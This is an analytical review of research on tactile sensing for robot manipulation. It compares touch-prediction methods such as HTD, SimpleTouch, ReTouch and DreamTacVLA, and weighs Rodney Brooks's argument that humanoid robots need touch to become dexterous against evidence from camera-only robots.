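Touch dreaming resembles Lee's approach, except that HTD learns to predict and act at the same time. Niu and colleagues present this single-stage training as simpler than pretraining on touch separately or feeding predicted touch to a policy or planner. Other groups have since tried all of these options, and some have just given a policy touch readings as an extra input.

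### Robots that receive touch as an input

*TACT* (Murooka, Hoshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most like the ACT comparison in the HTD study. The team added touch to ACT on the RHP7 Kaleido, a life-size humanoid from Kawasaki. They mounted 163 sensor cells on its chest, arms and wrists, and recorded 27 demonstrations of it lifting a fragile paper box between its arms. A trial failed if the robot dropped or deformed the box.

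The robot succeeded in 10 of 14 trials with both camera images and touch, in 6 without touch and in 4 without images. Without touch, it tended to leave a small gap between its arm and the medium-sized box, which then fell. Without images, it tended to crush the box.

Murooka and colleagues took unusual care to compare the policies fairly. They alternated between policies so that wear on the boxes affected every policy, and the person who judged whether a box was crushed did not know which policy was running. But with only 14 trials, a gap of at least four successes would appear about a quarter of the time even if touch made no difference.

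The cells on the Kaleido also measure proximity, so they can detect an object just before contact. The policy "without touch" therefore also lost a short-range distance sense, which alone might help an arm close a small gap. But proximity is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because the policy with images and touch still did best in a simulated task where the robot tipped a box onto its side and the cells registered only contact.

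Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger difference in *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping*, a study of 600 trials that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They built a five-fingered hand with 17 camera-based tactile sensors. Each sensor films a soft surface from the inside as an object dents it, and resolves details of 0.1 millimetres. The hand had to grasp one object and then a second while still holding the first. It succeeded in every trial with touch and in 53.5% of trials without it.

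However, the 53.5% figure for a robot without touch seems to have been calculated rather than measured in separate trials. In 46.5% of the trials, the first object ended up where it would have collided with the second. Zhao and colleagues state that a robot without touch inevitably fails in such cases, and the two percentages add up to exactly 100. With touch, the robot worked out how the first object was lying and switched to a different grasp. The result shows that the sensors were accurate enough for this replanning. It is less informative about learned policies such as HTD, because the software relied on known object shapes and precomputed grasps.

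Touch can also reveal properties that are hard to see. TactileAloha, a two-armed robot, handled Velcro and zip ties, whose front and back are easier to tell apart by feel. Tohoku University's *Physical AI Uses Both Sight and Touch to Manipulate Objects* (2025) reports higher success rates than conventional vision-based methods but does not quantify the gain.

*Heterogeneous Tactile Transformer* (2026) describes a robot hand that performed a task with a toy screw without any external camera. The hand succeeded in at most 10% of attempts when it used only its joint positions. Force readings from the fingertips raised this to 45%. The success rate reached 90% (36 of 40 attempts) when a pretrained encoder turned the fingertip sensors' images into latents. Two other pretrained encoders did no better than 10%, so an encoder pretrained on a lot of touch data does not necessarily produce useful latents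 for a new hand.

Each of these experiments used the sensors its team happened to have. *Brain-Aligned Tactile Representations for Dexterous Robot Learning* (Chung, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon, compared different kinds of sensors on simulated hands that learned to manipulate objects within their grasp. The location of the sensors mattered more than their type or resolution, and covering the whole hand closed most of the performance gap to a policy with privileged information from the simulator. Across three tasks, the most useful signal was the force and torque at each sensor.

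By this standard, the hands on Niu's robot have sensors in the right places. But each sensor probably returns only one number, which cannot show whether an object is pressing straight down or pulling sideways.

### Why touch helps some policies more than others

Niu and colleagues found that touch readings did not consistently improve ACT. Four other groups, including Murooka's, gave ACT touch and saw its average performance rise. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Feel the Future*, reported an increase from 34.9% to 47.0% across four tasks with a robot arm. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTouch*, found that adding touch raised ACT's performance from 30.3% to 42.8% in six simulated tasks and from 22.5% to 32.5% in four real ones. Heng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *ViTacFormer*, also found that ACT did better with touch.

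If touch had raised ACT's success rate by 12 points on Niu's robot too, HTD's 30-point lead would have shrunk by up to 12 points, and the 90.9% figure would have been lower.

A shortage of demonstrations does not fully explain why it didn't, because Murooka and colleagues had only 27, fewer than Niu and colleagues had for any task. However, Murooka and colleagues' policy received far fewer readings, with 326 numbers at each moment compared with 2,124 for Niu and colleagues' policy. Heng and colleagues reduced the detailed images from their fingertip sensors to forces and torques before passing them to the policy.

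The results are more mixed for vision-language-action models (VLAs). These are large policies that build on a network pretrained on images and text, and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *ReTouch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added touch to two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence. The average score fell from 45.6% to 43.8% for π0 and rose from 51.5% to 53.1% for its successor, π0.5.

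The changes in individual tasks were larger. With touch, both models improved by more than 17 points at picking up a pipette and pressing its button, but got at least 15 points worse at grasping transparent bottles. Results were similarly mixed in Yang and colleagues' simulated tasks. A version of π0.5 with touch inserted a tube in 72% of attempts, up from 34%, but lifted a can in 26%, down from 59%. Its average over all six tasks hardly changed.

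Touch therefore seems to help most when success depends on details of the contact that the cameras miss. In a simple lift, the images may already contain nearly everything the policy needs, and the extra touch readings give it more chances to learn accidental patterns.

A policy may also fail to use available touch data. In their review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2026) describe this as a known problem when researchers simply append touch readings to the other inputs. Some groups counter it by hiding or blurring camera images during part of training, so that the network has to rely on touch. Touch dreaming is another way to address this problem.

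How a network encodes touch can also make a large difference. Yang and colleagues gave their policy either a single token summarising each tactile sensor or all 197 tokens from a pretrained encoder, which preserve the location of contact on the sensor. Across four simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 39.0% of attempts without touch, 57.5% with the summary and 74.3% with all the tokens. The ReTouch policy scored 83.6% when it grouped its readings by finger and region, and 69.1% when it received them as one long list.

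The ReTouch result makes it more plausible that HTD's lead over ACT comes partly from encoding each finger separately. But preserving the sensor layout does not always help. Murooka and colleagues tried a network that used information about which cells were neighbours, and it did slightly worse than their simpler one.

### Predicting touch only during training

No other group appears to have rerun HTD. Its closest successor is SimpleTouch, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. They cite touch dreaming among earlier predictive methods but did not compare SimpleTouch with HTD.

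SimpleTouch adds a separate part to π0.5 that processes touch. During training, this part also predicts tactile latents for ten future moments, up to 50 time steps ahead. The part of the network that produces movements receives the current touch but not the predicted touch, so the robot can skip the predictions after training. In HTD, the target latents come from a slowly changing copy of the policy's own encoder, while SimpleTouch gets them from a fixed encoder that another group had already trained on touch data.

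Yang and colleagues removed the predictions but kept the current touch readings. The average success rate over four simulated tasks was 68.8% without prediction and 74.3% with it. Each version made 100 attempts per task, so chance could explain the difference, though not easily. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points. More than half of the gain came from putting down a bottle, where the success rate rose from 37% to 50%. On the other three tasks it rose by 2 to 5 points.

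Receiving touch as an input helped this policy far more, by about 30 points. In Niu and colleagues' account, by contrast, touch as an input did little for ACT, and prediction made it useful. Touch dreaming may therefore matter most when a policy would otherwise make poor use of its touch readings. SimpleTouch starts with an encoder that already extracts useful information from touch, so the policy has less to learn from the prediction task.

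The timing of the predictions also mattered. A version that predicted touch only at the last of the ten moments averaged 68.5%, no better than one that predicted nothing. Predicting only the end of a movement doesn't train a policy to anticipate when the bottle will reach the table or how the pressure will change as the hand lets go. The result supports predicting touch at every step of the action chunk, as HTD does.

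On a real robot arm, SimpleTouch averaged 71.3% over four tasks, with 20 trials of each, while a rival called FTP-1 averaged 62.5%. Xiang and colleagues report that FTP-1 was pretrained on 3,000 hours of data from 21 types of tactile sensor. SimpleTouch learned each task from 50 demonstrations, so its result suggests that a policy with a good encoder does not need touch pretraining on that scale. Yang and colleagues did not test removing the predictions on the real robot, so their evidence that prediction itself helps comes entirely from simulation.

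*TacWAM* (2026) describes another system that is trained to predict future touch but does not feed the predictions back to the robot. Xiang and colleagues cite six further studies of this approach, covering imitation learning, reinforcement learning and VLAs. All six reported better results on contact-rich tasks with prediction than without it. That consistency is encouraging, but each team tested its own method, and a team that found no benefit would have had little reason to publish.

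*ImplicitRDP* (2025) adds a different training task that uses a "virtual target" to shape how the network represents force. Niu and colleagues avoid hand-designed targets of this kind because some depend on a particular arrangement of sensors. Their network instead learns its own latents, which they found worked better as targets than raw touch readings.

### Using the predictions while the robot works

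Heng and colleagues had already combined touch prediction with dexterous hands in 2025. Their system, ViTacFormer, controls two robot arms with five-fingered hands. It predicts the upcoming forces and torques at the fingertips, then uses those predictions to choose its movements.

Touch predictions are poor early in training, and a policy that depended on them would learn the wrong associations. The policy therefore receives the touch that the hands actually recorded next for the first 75% of training. It receives its own predictions for the remaining 25%, so that it adapts to their errors before it controls a robot.

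ViTacFormer learned each task from 50 demonstrations, and its success rates were about 50% higher than those of earlier methods. It also made a hamburger in 11 stages over two and a half minutes. Heng and colleagues report that it performed significantly worse without touch predictions. They tested each shorter task ten times, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

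Ye and colleagues' system, DreamTacVLA, goes a step further by drafting a movement, predicting what the tactile sensor will register if the robot carries it out, and then revising the draft. For example, a robot inserting a USB plug could predict that the plug would hit the edge of the socket and adjust the movement before making it.

DreamTacVLA averaged 84.1% success over four real-world tasks, compared with 54.7% without prediction. This is the largest effect in any of these studies, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the described trials. Ye and colleagues say they ran 100 trials three times for each result. The average of three such runs can only end in .0, .3 or .7, but most of the reported averages do not, including 35.2% and 81.1%. The runs are also implausibly similar. At a success rate near 50%, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs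 of 100 trials, but the reported standard deviations range from 0.2 to 1.1. The team may have scored or counted the trials differently from its description, so the 29-point gain is weak evidence of how much prediction helps.

The tests of ViTacFormer and DreamTacVLA without prediction also do not show why prediction helped. Removing it takes away both a training task for the network and information the robot uses while it works, and either loss could have lowered the success rate.

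Yang and colleagues built two more versions of SimpleTouch that kept predicting touch after training. One generated the predictions together with the movements, and the other generated them first and then used them to choose the movements. Both did worse than the version that predicted touch only during training. They also took longer to produce a set of movements, at 1.02 and 1.46 seconds instead of 0.62.

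The ReTouch experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. ReTouch controls a five-fingered hand on a robot arm and predicts touch over a chunk of 16 movements. As the robot carries out the chunk, the policy uses new readings to update both its predictions and the remaining movements. If a bottle starts to slip, for example, the policy no longer acts on a forecast that assumed a firm grip.

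Across seven tasks with 20 trials each, ReTouch scored 83.6%. It scored 68.4% when it kept the forecast from the start of each chunk while still updating its movements, and 67.6% when it had no forecast. Zhang and colleagues call these figures success rates, but some tasks gave partial credit, so the figures are more like the task scores in the HTD study.

The table compares the average results with and without touch prediction in the three studies that give both figures.

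| Study | How the policy used its predictions | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Only during training | 68.8% | 74.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Generated together with the movements | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Generated first, then used to choose the movements | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed at the start of each chunk | 67.6% | 68.4% |
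| Zhang and colleagues | Updated during the chunk | 67.6% | 83.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | Used to revise a draft movement | 54.7% | 84.1% |

Yang's and Zhang's results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, a policy that acted on a forecast without updating it did about as well as a policy with no forecast. Predictions made a clear difference while the robot was working only when it kept correcting them, which Yang and colleagues did not try.

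One of Zhang's results does count against touch dreaming. The version with a fixed forecast used the same trained network as the full system, so it had received the same training in prediction. If that training improves a policy by itself, this version should have clearly outperformed the one without prediction, but it scored only 0.8 points higher. Outdated forecasts may have cancelled out a real benefit, especially as the network had been trained with updated forecasts and no longer received them. Testing this would require a version of ReTouch that uses touch prediction only during training, as HTD does.

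The 15-point advantage of updating the forecast is also uncertain. Nearly three-quarters of it came from two of the seven tasks, retrieving a beaker from a drawer and transferring liquid with a pipette. On recorded data, updating made the forecasts only about 0.9% more accurate and reduced movement errors by about 2.1%. These differences are surprisingly small next to the gap in scores, although small errors can build up when a robot acts on them.

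Updating also takes time, so the full version of ReTouch holds its last command while it computes the next update. When the robot kept moving instead, each correction arrived about one step late and the score dropped to 75.8%. On a humanoid, a pause in the hands could disrupt a task such as carrying tea, even though the legs would keep balancing.

### Planning, correcting and replacing touch

Prediction can also help a robot choose between movements, as it did in Calandra's experiment. Xiang and colleagues describe VT-WM, which samples possible sequences of movements, predicts the images and touch that each would produce, and uses those predictions to plan. *ForeTac* (2026) presents a network that predicts 16 steps of touch for a proposed set of movements.

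Other systems use predictions to detect when something goes wrong. OmniVTA, which Xiang and colleagues also review, compares predicted with actual contact 60 times a second and corrects the movement when they differ. A robot that predicts it will feel a shelf under a book could react as soon as that contact fails to occur. According to the review, such methods have so far worked best in short tasks like pushing, wiping and stacking. Predicting touch far ahead remains unproven, and the large forecasting networks often run too slowly to catch a sudden slip.

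Forecasts are also hard to judge because touch often stays the same from one moment to the next, so a network can achieve a low average error by predicting no change. Xiang and colleagues point out that a brief spike in force barely affects that average, though it may decide the task. *TouchWorld* (2026) therefore compares its trained network with a baseline that copies the current touch reading. The baseline got the timing of contact right 70.4% of the time, and the network 86.3%. Without a baseline like this, ViTacFormer's average prediction error of 0.08 on a normalised scale is hard to interpret.

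Predicted touch might replace a touch sensor. In simulation, *PredTac* (2026) compared policies that received predicted touch with policies that received the simulator's own touch signals. On three tasks, the policies succeeded in 27.0%, 52.0% and 44.7% of attempts with predicted touch, and in 27.0%, 52.3% and 48.7% with the simulator's signals. Policies with vision alone did 8 to 14 percentage points worse than those with predicted touch, but they were trained separately, so the touch information may not account for the whole difference.

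*DexHLM* (2026), a November dataset of people handling objects while moving around, applies a similar approach to human recordings. A network estimates touch from first-person video, and the estimates help identify when the hands are in contact with something. If the estimates became accurate enough, a method like touch dreaming might be trained on video of people who wore no sensors. *DexHLM* uses them only to process the recorded movements, and still recommends real sensors for robots that have reliable ones.

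### Why the results cannot be ranked

Relative gains like HTD's 90.9% are especially misleading when compared across studies. Measured against ACT without touch, SimpleTouch's gain on the real robot was 217%, DreamTacVLA's was 141% and TACT's was 67%. SimpleTouch's figure is so large partly because ACT succeeded in only 22.5% of trials on those tasks. Unlike HTD, SimpleTouch also builds on π0.5, which had already been trained on a great deal of other robot data and succeeded in 37.5% of trials without touch.

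The same method can do well in one laboratory and badly in another. ViTacFormer came close to solving its developers' shorter tasks, but averaged only 33.1% when Zhang and colleagues trained it for their own robot. There, it never transferred the liquid, though it beat ReTouch at retrieving the beaker. T3, the encoder that worked best in SimpleTouch, was one of the two that reached no more than 10% on the toy-screw task in *Heterogeneous Tactile Transformer*.

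Touch sensors differ widely between robots. The Kaleido robot has 163 touch-sensing cells spread over its upper body, while a camera-based sensor can record thousands of points on one fingertip. Some sensors measure sideways force and others only pressure. Xiang and colleagues note that software developed for one sensor often works poorly with another, and that most studies measure success on narrow tasks that are hard to compare.

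Shared simulated tasks, like the six that Yang and colleagues used, allow fairer comparisons because every policy is tested with the same objects and sensors. None of those six involves walking or balancing. Among the studies with real humanoids, Murooka's tested touch as an input but did not predict it, so HTD's own trials are the main evidence on whether predicting touch helps a robot that also has to balance.

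## Whether humanoid robots need touch to become dexterous

HTD learns from touch as well as sight, but some prominent humanoid companies have focused on cameras. In September 2025, Figure announced that it would teach its robots new skills from first-person video of people. Tesla was having workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did tasks like folding a T-shirt.

The same month, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this approach will fail. Brooks is an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. He writes that investors have asked why it doesn't build humanoids.

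### Brooks's argument

Brooks starts with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, three successes of machine learning. In all three, engineers prepare the raw data before the main training begins. Speech software typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to compress voices while keeping them intelligible. Image software uses convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Their design is based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models break text into tokens, and writing is itself an old technology for storing speech.

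Nobody has developed a standard way to record a touch, send it to someone else and play it back, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal matter. Brooks thinks trying to teach dexterity without this knowledge is probably an expensive mistake.

Human touch involves a lot of information to record. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure that dents the skin, some to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others to the skin stretching. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

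Video of such a task shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Brooks considers data from remotely operated robots only slightly better, because operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.

He also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing, because a policy turns current sensor readings directly into movements, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

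The match demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks because the woman learned to light matches before she lost her sense of touch, rather than learning without touch from the start. One of Brooks's readers made this objection, and another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He added that someone without touch cannot reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel.

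In another reply, Brooks narrowed his claim to systems that use only ordinary colour cameras. He left open whether robots could succeed with other kinds of sensors.

The comparison with speech, images and language is also inconclusive, because it shows that carefully prepared data helped in those three fields, not that dexterity is impossible without it. Another reader pointed out that sceptics once thought a machine could not master language without experiencing the things words refer to. The reader added that language models had the whole internet to learn from, and that no collection of dexterity data comes close.

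### What HTD contributes to the dispute

HTD is most relevant to the premise about missing touch data. The demonstrations recorded by Niu and colleagues show that a laboratory can already store touch in a form a robot can learn from. However, these recordings contain the robot's touch, which is much coarser than a person's. Each robot hand has about a sixteenth as many sensors as a human hand has receptors for light touch.

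HTD's network also prepares touch data the way Brooks recommends, by arranging the readings from each patch of skin as a small map and processing the maps with convolutional layers. Predicting latents worked better than predicting raw readings, which supports Brooks's view that the form of the data matters, although HTD learned much of that form itself.

HTD does not test the premise about video, because it learned from a remotely operated robot and never from recordings of people. It also has no explicit plan of the kind Brooks describes, yet it completed 63 of 100 trials, which shows that a policy can fairly often succeed without one on practised tasks. The trials provide little evidence about the full range of things human hands can do.

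The trials also don't establish that touch is necessary, since part of HTD's lead over ACT may come from its network layout. The ACT comparison also added joint forces and skin readings at the same time, so it leaves open whether a robot needs sensitive skin or could manage with force sensors in its joints. Brooks believes some of the sensing has to be in the skin.

### Household tasks without touch sensors

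To show how far robots were from human dexterity, Brooks cited a list of household challenges by his Robust AI colleague Benjie Holson. The list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, has five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Holson thought that robots trained from demonstrations had four main limitations: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. He chose tasks that he expected to require progress beyond these limits.

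Robots completed most of the tasks within months. In December 2025, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, with videos of its robots doing the tasks in the middle column below.

| Event | Done by Physical Intelligence | Not done, or not within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) | The two easier doors |
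| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt; turn a sock inside-out | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window; make a peanut butter sandwich; use a key | None |
| Fingertips | Use a dog-waste bag | Roll up socks; peel an orange without a tool |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter; clean peanut butter off the gripper; wash a greasy pan | None |

Other groups completed some of the remaining tasks. IHMC Robotics won the bronze medal for doors in October 2025 by getting a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics completed the sock-rolling task.

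Scientific American's interview with Holson, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks, but the company's own account supports ten. The eleventh is probably peeling an orange, which its robot did with a tool. Physical Intelligence says this broke the rules and doesn't count it as a success.

Despite the headline, the company's robots were arms with simple grippers, not humanoids with hands. Some were on a fixed stand and others on a mobile base. Holson's rules allowed wheeled robots, but the results do not show that a robot could do the same tasks with five-fingered hands while balancing on two legs. The robots also could not do one task because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

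Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensors, but he learned on a visit to the company that the robots had none. Instead, cameras on the wrists showed how the rubber on the fingers and the objects changed shape under pressure. When the robot spread peanut butter, for example, the images showed the knife bending and the bread flattening.

This works best when something visibly deforms. If a rubber fingertip compresses by a millimetre for every 2 newtons, a grip of 4 newtons dents it by 2 millimetres, which a nearby camera can probably detect. A contact a hundred times stiffer would dent by only 0.02 millimetres under the same force. The gripper's position could be another clue, because a gripper stops sooner when it closes on an object than when it closes on nothing.

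The robots were unreliable, with an average success rate of 52% and average task progress, which credits partial completion, of 72%. A medal required only one uncut video of a robot completing the task within ten times Holson's own time, so a policy that failed half the time could still win one.

Physical Intelligence did not aim for the highest possible success rate here, and it collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks. But its policies started from a model already trained on a large amount of other robot data. A version without this robot pretraining never completed a task and averaged 9% progress.

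The demonstrations came from people operating robots, so this success is not evidence that video of people is enough. But it weakens the broader claim that cameras cannot provide the information a robot needs for delicate work. Holson himself said he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision, and cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

He still regards reliability and safety as the main obstacles. A policy that works in a video may fail when the table, lighting or sock changes, and each step towards handling such variety seems to require about ten times as much data. In April 2026, after a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record, Brooks similarly warned against inferring general competence from a single performance, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

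### Tight fits from cameras and practice

Engineers often cite tight fits as a reason for giving robots touch, because the last millimetre of an insertion is hard to see. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, March 2026) challenged this argument with a system that uses only camera images and the robot's joint state. The team tested it on four tasks that can require millimetre or sub-millimetre precision. The robot drove a screw with a 3-millimetre thread using an electric screwdriver, fastened a zip tie, and plugged in an Ethernet cable and a charger.

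The system starts with a large pretrained policy that proposes a chunk of movements. A separate network compresses the policy's internal representation of the scene into one short list of numbers, the "RL token". A small third network then learns through practice to adjust the proposed movements. It looks for a chunk a that makes

Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

as large as possible. Here x combines the RL token with the robot's joint state, ã is the chunk that the large policy proposed, and Q estimates how likely the movements are to lead to success. The second term penalises large departures from the proposal, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The robot therefore refines a movement that nearly works instead of searching at random.

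A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and can take control when the robot gets stuck. After at most a few hours of practice, the success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%. The robot also completed the hardest phase of the tasks up to three times faster, in one case faster than an expert operator.

The result suggests that tight fits don't always require touch sensors. The 3.5-millimetre clearance in HTD's block task is large by comparison. Practice also lets a policy learn from its own mistakes, which HTD could not do. Practice might therefore have provided some of the gain that HTD showed over ACT.

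But the robot still failed about a third of the time on the screw, and Xu and colleagues did not test a version with touch. Touch might have shortened the practice, or it might have raised the final success rate, as it did for another policy in the simulated tube insertion.

Physical Intelligence has since released a newer model, π0.7, which the company itself describes as a "step-change in generalization". In October 2026, it began letting outside developers adapt its models to their own robots. In a statement that Physical Intelligence published in February 2026, a customer reported higher success rates and faster order packing with each generation of the models. The customer also mentioned less fatigue for its "remote intervention team", so people were still stepping in when the robots failed.

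### Touch sensors outside the laboratory

Cameras have a practical advantage as well. Holson describes touch sensors as more expensive and delicate than cameras, and far less mature.

Tesla may be an example. *Media Monitor* (2026), a roundup that summarises the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, says the news site The Information reported in September that fragile touch sensors, hand assembly and supplier issues threatened Tesla's target of making 1,000 Optimus humanoids a week by the end of the year. This account is third-hand and gives no failure rate for the sensors. If it is correct, Tesla has been fitting touch sensors to a robot that it trains largely from video.

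Tesla also applied for a patent on a touch-sensitive skin in September 2025, the month of Brooks's essay. The skin has a pressure-sensitive material between flexible layers and is moulded to fit the thumb, fingers and palm. The patent office published the application in October 2026 but had not granted the patent. The filing does not show that Optimus uses the skin.

The HTD project also had hardware trouble. The left hand failed around the time of filming, and Niu and colleagues thank a colleague, Howard Han, for helping to repair the dexterous hands. They don't specify whether the sensors, motors or wiring had broken. The sensors may not have been at fault, since five-fingered hands are complicated machines. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

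Sensor prices may be less of a problem than Holson suggests. Fierce Sensors' *Delicate touch* reports a claim by the Chinese manufacturer PaXini that sensors like its own cost more than $14,000 each five years ago and now sell for about $27. PaXini also claims that 80% of the world's humanoid robots use its sensors. The company has a commercial interest in both claims, and neither shows how long a sensor lasts.

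Bosch also has a commercial interest in robot touch. It is the largest maker of MEMS, tiny mechanical sensors built on silicon chips, and demand from carmakers has weakened. At a company event in June 2026, its executives presented humanoid hands as a new market. Stefan Hartung, the chief executive, said that humans have 4 million touch sensors, and that four years of worldwide sensor production would barely be enough to give 12,500 robots that many each.

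That comparison implies a supply of about 50 billion sensors over four years. The HTD robot has 2,124 sensors on its two hands, so that supply would equip more than 23 million such robots. The calculation is only illustrative because tactile skins may not use MEMS at all, but a shortage on Hartung's scale would arise only if robots needed as many sensors as people have.

Bosch is also developing a humanoid hand with Schunk, a German gripper maker. Industry EMEA's *Schunk Partners With Bosch To Develop Industrial Humanoid Robot Hands* (2026), an AI-adapted version of company material, describes a working demonstrator that adjusts its grip to different materials. The article gives no success rates or lifetimes for the hand and does not mention touch sensors. Wessling (2026) reports in *NEURA Robotics partners with Bosch to advance German-made robotics* that Bosch has also invested in the German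 humanoid company Neura Robotics, and that the two plan to collect work and movement data in Bosch's factories.

The current HTD preprint lists a Bosch affiliation for five of its eleven authors, including Niu, who is also at Carnegie Mellon. Bosch stands to gain if robot makers conclude that touch is essential. There is no sign that this influenced the trials, and the US National Science Foundation partly funded the work, but Bosch's stake is another reason for an independent group to repeat the trials.

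Touch sensors alone do not make a hand dexterous. Many of the robots at the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2026 had five-fingered hands with touch sensors. A Fierce Sensors reporter watched one humanoid put a computer mouse into a small box and then drop the box while closing it. Its engineers tried at least twice more to get through the whole demonstration.

### Where touch is likely to matter

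Brooks seems to be right that touch matters for full human dexterity, but robots have done more with cameras than his essay suggested. Robots without touch sensors can wipe, fold and even spread things, at least some of the time. In these tasks, the robot can usually see the contact or its effects.

The case for touch is strongest when the robot can't see what it is touching. A camera is little help in feeling for keys in a pocket, and Holson told Scientific American that nobody yet knows how robots will do this. None of his original tasks requires such a search. The closest is turning a sock inside-out, which requires the gripper to pinch fabric inside the sock but doesn't require the robot to identify what it has found.

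Touch should also help with objects that are both stiff and fragile. An eggshell hardly changes shape before it cracks, so a camera can show little warning, unlike with bread, which visibly flattens under a knife. The evidence is mixed for tight fits, since touch has helped in several experiments but robots have also done sub-millimetre work using cameras and practice.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept his earlier estimate that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no sooner than 2030, and he hopes by 2040. These forecasts will not soon settle whether humanoid robots need touch, because cameras could prove sufficient for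 many useful jobs without contradicting either one.

A more informative test would train the same pretrained policy with and without touch, on the same robot and demonstrations. The tasks would include inserting a tightly fitting part, finding a hidden object and handling something fragile. For the insertion and the fragile object, the researchers would run some trials with a clear view of the fingers and others with the wrist cameras covered. If touch helped only when the cameras were covered, it would mainly be a substitute for sight, but if it also helped with a clear view, it would be supplying information the images lack.

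The amount of training should vary too. Physical Intelligence's policies were trained on far more robot data than HTD. If touch helped less as the policy received more data or practice, it would speed up learning but not be required for dexterity. Faster learning could still justify the sensors, because demonstrations are expensive to collect.

Niu and colleagues did not test a version of HTD that predicts touch during training but receives only camera images and joint positions as input. If this version worked as well as the full HTD, only the robots used to collect demonstrations would need touch sensors, so the sensors' fragility would matter much less in everyday use.

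Such a study would need many more trials than most studies so far have run. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 50% to 65%, it would need about 170 attempts at a task with each version, compared with 20 in the HTD trials.
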